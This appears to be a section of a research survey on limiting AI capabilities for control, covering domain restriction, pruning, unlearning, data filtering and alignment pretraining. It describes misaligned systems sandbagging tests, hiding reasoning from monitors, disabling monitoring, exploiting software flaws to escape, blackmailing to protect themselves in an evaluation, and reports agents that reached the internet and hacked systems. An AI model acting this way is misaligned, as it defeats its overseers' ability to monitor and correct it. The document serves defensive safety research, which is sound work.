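| Upper bound for any prompt | (4 × 0.05)¹⁰, about 1 in 10 million | (4 × 0.01)¹⁰, about 1 in 100 trillion |

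A clever prompt might make L almost certain to write the off-topic answer, but this increases the ratio, so the system rejects the answer. The answer can pass only if L's average probability per token is 0.04 or less, and then L is extremely unlikely to write it. The bound on the tax answer is also low, because any exact sequence of words is improbable. But the bound is still about 1,000 times L's probability of writing that answer, so it hardly restricts it.

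Emde and colleagues tested the method on medical questions, using a Llama model with eight billion parameters and a guide with 184 million. The unrestricted model answered 73.4% of the questions in a medical test correctly. They then counted a question only if the model got it right and the system also accepted the correct answer. With a bound of 1 in 100,000 on every off-topic text in their sample, the score was 66.7%, a loss of about a tenth of the correct answers. With a bound of 1 in 10 billion, it was 47.7%, a loss of about a third.

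The guide only has to recognise text from its domain, so it can be small and need little compute. It would be very hard to lead off topic if the operator used it alone, but it is much worse at answering medical questions than the model it guides.

The guarantee applies to each off-topic text separately, and there are far too many such texts to add up their probabilities. Emde and colleagues consider a service that handles ten requests a second, or about 315 million a year, and suggest a bound of roughly one in a billion. At that bound, the service should produce any one forbidden text less than once a year on average. But for a list of 1,000 forbidden texts, the bound allows up to 315 appearances a year, and there are vastly more than 1,000 possible off-topic answers. They also measured the bound on a finite sample of off-topic texts, so a text outside the sample could have a weaker one.

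The guide does not see the prompt, which protects it from manipulation but causes a different kind of mistake. "Once a year" is a sensible answer to someone who asks a tax assistant how often a return is due, but the guide would also accept it as an answer to how often to shower. Emde and colleagues suggest training L to repeat the subject of the question in its answer. A small guide may also fail to distinguish true statements about tax from false ones, so the bound keeps the system on its subject but does not make its advice correct.

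### Making a model that lacks other abilities

If an AI tax assistant has never learned chess, no prompt will reveal a hidden ability to play it. *On the creation of narrow AI* (Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark, 2025) examines two ways to produce such a model: training it only on its own subject, and cutting down a general model.

Training a model on only one subject can fail because hard skills build on simpler ones. Michaud and colleagues trained small networks on strings of ones and zeros. In each of four simple tasks, the network had to determine whether four particular positions held an odd or even number of ones. The hard task was the same but covered all 16 positions. Of 40 networks trained on all five tasks, 27 learned the hard one. None of the 40 trained on only the hard task learned it within two billion examples.

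The network probably learns the four simple answers first and then combines them, which is far easier than dealing with 16 positions at once. A tax assistant might similarly need to learn reading and arithmetic from texts unrelated to tax. But Michaud and colleagues call their task contrived and point out that many specialised systems do well with specialised data. A self-driving car, for example, doesn't have to train on a large part of the internet.

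The alternative is to train a general model and then narrow it. The developer can prune the model, deleting the parts of the network that matter little for the chosen task and then retraining the rest. The developer can also use distillation, training another model to imitate the general model on that task only.

Pruning is difficult when skills share neurons, the simple processing units of the network. A network may have to represent more features than it has neurons, in which case each neuron takes part in representing several. If the same neurons compared two incomes in a tax calculation and the values of two pieces in chess, deleting them to remove the chess skill would also damage the tax advice, while keeping them would leave part of the chess skill in place.

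Michaud and colleagues saw this in networks that had learned two separate families of odd-or-even tasks. They tried to keep the hard task from one family and remove the hard task from the other. Even when they pruned as much as they could without losing the wanted skill, a little retraining often restored part of the unwanted one. The overlap varied with the random numbers each network started from. They got a much cleaner separation by first training the network further on the wanted skill, with a penalty that pushed all the weights of unneeded neurons towards zero. After that, they couldn't recover the unwanted skill.

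They also pruned a Llama model with one billion parameters and retrained it on Python code. For a given size and amount of data, the pruned model predicted Python code better than a model trained from scratch or one distilled from a larger Llama. Removing neurons at random worked about as well as removing the ones that seemed least important for Python. If the network had a separate set of Python neurons, they couldn't find it by ranking neurons this way.

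The Python experiment provides good evidence about efficiency but little about safety, because Michaud and colleagues didn't measure what the pruned model could still do outside Python. A pruned model also keeps whatever was in the remaining weights. Lee and colleagues found that much of a model's hidden knowledge did not carry over when they distilled it into fresh weights, so a developer who cares most about removing other abilities might prefer distillation, even though it is less efficient.

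*Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) studies models that contain many sub-networks, called experts, and deletes the experts that hold dangerous knowledge. Removing biology mostly damaged neighbouring subjects. Ten biology and health subjects made up 15% of the questions in a general-knowledge test but accounted for 57–75% of the lost marks. On one model, RMU, a different removal method, reduced the score on those subjects to 60.4%, almost the same as the 59.8% left after deleting the experts. The loss seems to come mainly from the overlap between subjects rather than from the choice of method.

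A developer can try to prevent the overlap during training, as GRAM does with its modules. *Pristine Models* (2026), which puts unsafe knowledge in a detachable branch of the network, finds that the knowledge separates poorly unless training explicitly forces the separation. All these methods still require someone to name the subject to remove. An allowlist needs a cleaner separation between one subject and everything else.

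### Proposals to limit generality

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, in its 2025 edition, treats narrowness as one of three ways to keep an AI system manageable. It argues that risk generally rises with a system's autonomy, its generality and its intelligence, by which it means how well the system accomplishes goals within a domain. Systems that have all three are the hardest to align or control, so it proposes research on systems that go without at least one:

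- Minimally agentic systems have little or no autonomy.
- Domain-scoped systems have limited generality. Developers might produce them by unlearning or by distilling a general model for one domain.
- Capability-scoped systems have limited intelligence within their domain.

AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, is highly intelligent in this sense but has neither autonomy nor generality. A robotic lawn mower has autonomy but little intelligence or generality. A future self-driving car that outperformed every human driver would be autonomous and intelligent, but the Singapore Consensus describes its risk of escaping human control as negligible because it could only drive.

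The argument concerns loss of control, and a narrow system can still do harm in other ways. A self-driving car could hit a pedestrian, and someone could use a specialised biology program to design something dangerous. A system can also gain a property that its developer left out. For example, a customer can connect a model that only answers questions to tools and let it act by itself. It would be harder to give a tax assistant knowledge of virology, although retraining it or giving it a good textbook might partly work.

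In a 2019 report, *Reframing Superintelligence*, Eric Drexler made the related argument that a large collection of AI services, each doing a bounded job, could together provide general intelligence. Separate systems could handle translation, engineering and tax advice, so society would not need a single agent with broad abilities and goals of its own. Michaud and colleagues think this arrangement might reduce the risk of losing control, because a system needs a wide range of skills to operate independently in the world.

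A collection of narrow services may not stay narrow. If one agent can call all of them, together they cover a broader range of tasks than any one service does. The protection then depends on who connects the services and what permissions that agent has.

### Is a narrow model good enough?

The main objection to narrow models is that general ones are worth more commercially, because one model can serve thousands of uses, and are often better even at narrow tasks. Michaud and colleagues acknowledge that the best AI systems in any particular field are general ones. When companies want a specialised model, they usually fine-tune a general one instead of training from scratch. A tax firm that wanted a truly narrow assistant might have to pay more for it and get worse advice than a general model would give.

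Training a general model and then narrowing it partly answers this objection, because the narrowed model can inherit skills it would have struggled to learn on its own. But unwanted abilities may also survive in its weights, so a developer has to choose between that risk and training a narrow model from the start, which may be weak at its job.

Better methods might improve this choice, but how much depends on what makes general models intelligent. Michaud and colleagues describe two possibilities. If a model's ability comes from many separate, specialised mechanisms, a developer should in principle be able to copy the few that a task needs into a small network. If it comes from a single general method of reasoning, it may be very hard to make a narrow model as good as a general one. Their experiments don't settle which is right.

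Supporters of narrow models can reply that many high-stakes uses don't need generality. A program that checks for drug interactions or controls part of a power station has a fixed job, and its operator gains nothing from its ability to discuss unrelated subjects. When a mistake could be disastrous, an operator may reasonably accept somewhat worse performance in return for fewer ways to fail. The medical results of Emde and colleagues give one indication of how much performance might be lost. Losing a tenth of the correct answers might be acceptable if a doctor can look them up elsewhere, but losing a third probably would not be.

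The reply doesn't work as well for the research agents central to the case for control, because research draws on mathematics, programming, writing and knowledge of many fields. A severe restriction would remove much of a research agent's value but little of a customer-service assistant's.

### What leading developers did in 2026

No leading developer appears to restrict its main models to one domain. The closest examples from 2026 are blocklists around general models.

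Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public in June. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Fable 5 automatically passes certain requests to Claude Opus 4.8, a weaker model that lacks the reasoning ability to complete them. These requests involve hacking, biology, chemistry or copying the model through distillation. Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, has similar safeguards. *Last Week in AI #345* (2026) reports that it sends hacking requests to Opus 4.8 and flagged biology requests to Opus 5.

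Unlike a plain refusal, rerouting still gives an answer to a customer with a harmless question. But it protects only against requests that the system recognises. Fable 5, the public model, still has the ability to hack behind the rerouting. Anthropic describes Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 as the same underlying model, with some of the safeguards lifted in Mythos 5 for a small group of defenders and infrastructure providers. The headline of Bloomberg's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026) wrongly suggests that Fable 5 has lost this ability.

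Google restricted who could use its model rather than the range of domains it covered. For safety reasons, it released Gemini 4 Argon, then its most powerful model, only to selected users in September, according to AFP's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

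## What missing knowledge does to a misaligned system

Most research on filtering and unlearning deals with misuse, where the adversary is a person who asks a model for help with something dangerous. But a misaligned system also needs knowledge to do serious harm, so the same methods could help with control.

Anthropic points out that refusal training and the screening of answers, by contrast, leave the knowledge stored in the model.

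### The case for removal

Roger (2024) argues in *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights* that removing knowledge would make it harder for a misaligned system to take over even if it tried. In Carlsmith's terms, this makes the system's rogue options less likely to succeed without changing its motivations. A system with no knowledge of biology would struggle to threaten anyone with a biological weapon. Planning a takeover is also harder without information about how one might work, what is happening outside the company, and what countermeasures people have prepared.

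Another of Roger's examples uses false knowledge. Suppose a system believes it knows 100 flaws in the software around it, but its developers invented 90 of them and it can't tell which. If it needs three real flaws to get out, its chance of picking three in a row is

10/100 × 9/99 × 8/98,

or less than 1 in 1,000, and each attempt to use an invented flaw might expose it. The calculation assumes that the system can't test the flaws in private first, which a capable coding agent might be able to do.

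Nobody has yet made this work. Deeb and Roger's simple version failed, and so did O'Brien and colleagues' attempt with false biology papers. Even a working version might give users the invented information, and Roger notes that deceiving AI systems could make it harder to credibly promise them payment.

A low test score would not show that knowledge is gone, because a misaligned system might underperform on purpose. Roger expects the relearning test to work even in that case. Retraining a model on some of the removed facts should make it stop underperforming, which would also raise its score on the rest if it still knew them. If that score stays at the level of guessing, the model probably doesn't know those facts. Developers could use this result in an inability argument without knowing anything about the model's aims.

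The test could give a false result if a model resisted retraining. One method considered in the discussion of Roger's essay hides knowledge behind a password and makes the model very hard to retrain, so testers without the password would wrongly conclude that the knowledge was gone. This is one reason to try several kinds of retraining, which have broken most defences against retraining so far.

One reader wondered whether the test was too strict, since a model with everything about Harry Potter removed might need only a few facts to fill the gap. The reply was that a misaligned system might also notice the gap and fill it. For example, if a developer had replaced every fact with its opposite, the system could recover the truth by reversing its answers.

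### Which knowledge is worth removing

The argument is strongest for knowledge that is hard to rediscover. Biologists learned how particular viruses behave through experiments, and a system could not work out most of those results by reasoning alone. Roger includes virology in this group, along with most facts about the system's own situation, such as who runs the company that built it and what political pressures the company faces. Removing such facts would probably help even if the system could reason at length in ways that nobody could read.

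**Knowledge that a system can work out** is a weaker case. Roger's examples include common types of software flaw, methods of persuasion, and the reasons a misaligned system might pretend to be aligned. A capable model could probably rediscover these with enough time. But many current models write out their reasoning before they act, and a long chain of new ideas is hard to complete without writing some of it down. A model that has to invent a plan, rather than recall one it has memorised, may therefore reveal it to a monitor.

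In this case, removing the knowledge helps only if someone reads the model's reasoning and that reasoning reflects what the model is doing reasonably well. Anthropic's 2026 break-ins give some reason for doubt, because the company at first gave too much weight to its models' written statements that the internet was a simulation. Models may also learn to do more reasoning without writing it down.

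Removing knowledge protects least against misuse of **abilities the job needs**. A system that helps students with hacking exercises has to know how to break into computers, and a criminal could use the same knowledge. Roger therefore makes exceptions for systems that work on computer security, defences against persuasion, or alignment theory.

A company can at least limit how many copies of a model have the knowledge. With Roland and colleagues' removable modules, it could turn on the cybersecurity module for an agent that looks for software flaws and leave it off for an agent that writes marketing text. It could not turn off programming for an agent that does AI research, because programming is most of the work, and the agent could use that ability to sabotage the research. AI research agents are central to the case for control, but they are therefore among the hardest to make safe by removing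 knowledge.

### Why the argument fails for stronger systems

Roger expects AI systems to be able to rediscover more knowledge, or learn more from their prompts, as they improve. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Barez, Fu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that has lost a particular chemical recipe and reconstructs it from the harmless chemistry it still knows. Removing knowledge could help when systems first become both very useful and very dangerous, but Roger does not expect it to reduce the risk from radically superintelligent AI.

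Chess provides a small example of how a model fills such gaps. Marosi and Antal (2026), in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, trained models only on games in which nobody gave check, then showed them positions in which the king was in check, so many ordinary moves were illegal. To test whether the models had worked out the rule that a player must get out of check, they compared the same two moves in pairs of positions, where one move was legal in the first position and the other was legal in the second.

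The smallest model, with 9.7 million parameters, preferred the legal move in both positions in 65% of the pairs, and a model with 163 million parameters did so in 78%. A model that ignored the board would never do so, while models that had seen checks in training did so in 93–97% of the pairs. The larger model had inferred more of the missing rule from games that never showed it.

Missing knowledge is relatively easy to infer in chess, because players avoid moving their king into danger even in games without a check. Facts about a particular virus are less closely connected to the rest of a model's knowledge. The experiment is therefore better evidence about skills and general principles than about isolated facts.

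Marosi and Antal also filtered out 97% of the documents about the programming language Rust from the training data of a seven-billion-parameter model. On a set of short programming tasks, 18% of the model's attempts still compiled (were successfully translated into a form a computer can run), compared with 45% for an unfiltered model. When Marosi and Antal restored the missing documents and continued training, the model closed half of the gap in predicting Rust terms. This took 2.1% of the data that the unfiltered model had needed to reach the same accuracy.

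In experiments on single skills, such as chess and naming the capitals of countries, the amount of data needed to restore a skill fell as models became more capable overall. A deployed model can't normally retrain itself. But an agent that does AI research might be able to train a copy of itself on material it has collected, and a more advanced agent would need less material.

The same work supports filtering over unlearning. Chess models that had never learned to respond to check needed 5–20 times as much data to acquire the skill as models that had learned it and then lost it. The work also gives another reason to distrust low test scores. Among models that still scored close to the usual level for models never trained on a withheld skill, exact scores barely predicted which would acquire it with the least training. The performance of a comparable model with normal training was a much better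 predictor.

### Agents that can look things up

Tests by O'Brien and colleagues suggested that an agent with a search tool can find much of what its training left out. Developers can therefore rely on a gap in such an agent's knowledge only to the extent that they limit what it can read.

Facts about the system's own situation are especially hard to keep from it. If a company filters all discussion of its staff and security out of the training data, then uses the model internally with access to messages and source code, the model could learn within minutes who approves its work and which programs monitor it. Giving the model a stored copy of the web doesn't solve the problem either, unless the company filters that copy as carefully as the training data. Other agents can also pass information to the model.

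Limits on access have failed in practice. Mythos 5 reached the open internet by mistake, and a model that does so can also reach most of the information a filter removed. Anthropic paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after this incident and another that it had disclosed in July (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*).

A gap in a model's knowledge can still help its operator even if the model can look up what it lacks, because the search leaves a record. A model that already knows how to disable a monitoring program can act without warning, but if it has to look up the instructions, the operator has a chance to notice the search, provided someone is checking the log and the model can't alter it. This helps little if the operator reads the log a week later.

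### Leaving safety research out of the training data

A misaligned system may be safer if it knows less about its situation. *The case for removing alignment and ML research from the training dataset*, a 2023 essay, proposes training systems on data that excludes research on how people test and restrain AI. To deceive its developers reliably, a system would need to know that it is an AI model in training, how training changes it, what behaviour its overseers want, and how to tell a test from real use. If its developers could read its internal workings, it would also need to know roughly how they do that. The essay argues that a system almost certainly couldn't work all this out from scratch, and would have only one chance to get it right.

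The simplest filter would remove the main websites where people discuss alignment and the largest online archive of machine learning papers. The author guesses that this would catch about 80% of the relevant material. One reader thought removing whole sites was too crude and suggested using a language model to find material on narrower subjects, such as plans for testing whether AI systems deceive people. The author agreed that developers could make the filter more precise.

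Barez and colleagues suggest that unlearning could serve a similar purpose after training, and that it could also help developers diagnose a model's behavior. For example, if a model stops behaving well once it loses the knowledge that it is being tested, developers have evidence that it behaved well because of that knowledge.

The main objection is that people want AI systems to help with safety research, and a model that has never read any would be a poor assistant. The essay proposes training the model without this research, testing it, and teaching the research to selected copies only after they pass. Even those copies would not see the exact tests developers use to detect misalignment. This assumes the tests are good enough to justify trusting the copies, in which case control would be much less necessary.

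The essay also considers whether losing so many technical papers would make a model worse at reasoning in general. Training on code seems to help with other subjects, and research papers might too. The author doubts that removing the alignment websites would have much effect, since they are a tiny part of the training data, but is less sure about machine learning papers. For an AI research agent, the loss would be serious because those papers describe the work it does.

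A model without this material would also understand the risks of AI less well. It could falsely reassure the policymakers and members of the public who increasingly ask AI systems for advice. It might also misjudge its own actions, because the filter would remove much of what people have written about why an AI system shouldn't cheat on a task or seek more access than it needs.

Some critics think missing knowledge matters little, because a system capable of taking over could come up with the same ideas itself. This objection is strong for general ideas, such as the advantage of behaving well during a test, but weaker for details a system couldn't guess, such as how a particular company's monitoring works.

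Researchers have trained models from scratch on data filtered to remove material about subverting oversight. This greatly reduced the models' knowledge of how to do so while preserving their general knowledge of machine learning. The amount of such material is growing, and O'Brien points out that without filtering, future models will train on detailed accounts of the Hugging Face break-in. It is unclear how much this would help a misaligned model. Companies publish these accounts to help others learn from their mistakes, so keeping them secret would also harm safety.

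### Changing what a model tends to do

Writing about AI may also affect how models behave. A model that acts as an AI assistant might draw on descriptions of AI systems in its training data. If most of those systems lie or seize power, the model might do the same.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues at Geodesic Research, an AI safety organisation, and the UK AI Security Institute tested this idea in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026). They trained four versions of a language model with 6.9 billion parameters. The first received ordinary data. For the second, they replaced nearly all discussion of AI, about 9% of the documents, with other text. The other two received the ordinary data plus artificial documents, about 1% of the total, which showed AI systems behaving badly for one version and well for the other.

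The test had 4,174 questions. Each described a situation and offered one aligned action and one misaligned action. In one question, the model was designing its successor and could make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to the model's own. The misalignment score is the share of questions on which a model chose the misaligned action. The artificial documents covered the situations in 2,671 questions, and the researchers held back the other 1,503 to test whether the effect would spread to situations the documents didn't cover.

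| Training data | Situations covered by the documents | Held-back situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Random choices would score 50%, so the ordinary model's 45% doesn't show a strong preference for bad behaviour. The clearest result is the fall to 9%, with a similar fall on the held-back questions. The bad examples had a small effect that didn't spread to those questions.

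The difference lasted through further training. After all four models received the same fine-tuning and were instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on the good examples scored 9% and the ordinary one 34%. Adding the documents only near the end of pretraining gave most of the benefit. The drawback was a drop of 2–4 percentage points in average performance on seven general tests. O'Brien, who worked on the study, says the team did not make filtering a central recommendation because adding good examples worked far better.

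Anthropic found a similar effect in a larger model. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested the model in a fictional situation where an AI agent could blackmail someone to protect its own interests. Training on stories about admirable AI systems and documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The stories weren't about blackmail, which suggests that they changed the model's broader expectations of how an AI system behaves.

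*Anthropic's focus on hyperstition* disputes the conclusion some people drew from this work, that writing about misaligned AI is the root cause of misalignment. ("Hyperstition" is the idea that a prediction can help bring itself about.) Anthropic got better results from conversations in which the model gave careful advice to people facing ethical dilemmas. Kutasov and colleagues mainly blame gaps in Anthropic's safety training, which left the model to fall back on expectations from pretraining. Fiction about AI may have shaped those expectations without being the main cause of the misalignment.

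These methods change what a model tends to do without removing its knowledge. Tice and colleagues' best model trained on all the ordinary data, including the material on deception and hacking. Many of the added documents also described an AI system considering a harmful action, explained the action's appeal, and had the system reject it. If that model did misbehave, it would have at least as much relevant knowledge as a model trained without those documents.

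The fall from 45% to 9% is therefore evidence for alignment, and a control argument can't rely on it. The researchers say their questions measure "propensities rather than execution", because their models were too weak to carry out complicated plans. A stronger model might also choose the aligned answer because it recognised the test.

A developer could combine the two approaches by adding many examples of well-behaved AI and filtering out only the details that would be most useful to a misaligned system. Tice and colleagues suggest that filtering may still be worthwhile for detailed accounts of how developers monitor a model's written reasoning. Such narrow filtering would leave the model with most of what it needs to discuss AI risk and help with safety research.

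### The four kinds of limit compared

A safeguard doesn't depend on a model's aims if it would work equally well on a hostile model. Permissions can meet this standard, but the other three limits meet it only in some forms.

| Limit | What it limits | Does it need trust in the model's aims? | How developers test it | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permissions | Tools, files, network access and authority to act | No, if systems outside the model enforce them | Skilled people or a test copy of the model try to get past them | The job needs broad access, the isolation has a gap, or someone runs the model elsewhere |
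| Data filtering | What the model learns in training | No, if the model can't look up or work out what is missing | Comparison with an unfiltered model, then a relearning test | The filter misses documents, a prompt or search supplies the information, or a capable model infers it |
| Unlearning | What a trained model still knows or can use | No, if the knowledge is gone; unclear if it is only hidden | Retraining on some of the removed facts and testing on others | Retraining restores the knowledge, or the removal damages related abilities |
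| Domain restriction | The subjects and tasks the system handles | Yes, if the model has to decline; no, if it lacks the ability or an outside filter blocks the answer | Off-topic requests, including disguised ones, and samples of other abilities | The job is broad, the harm is inside the permitted domain, or an untested ability remains |
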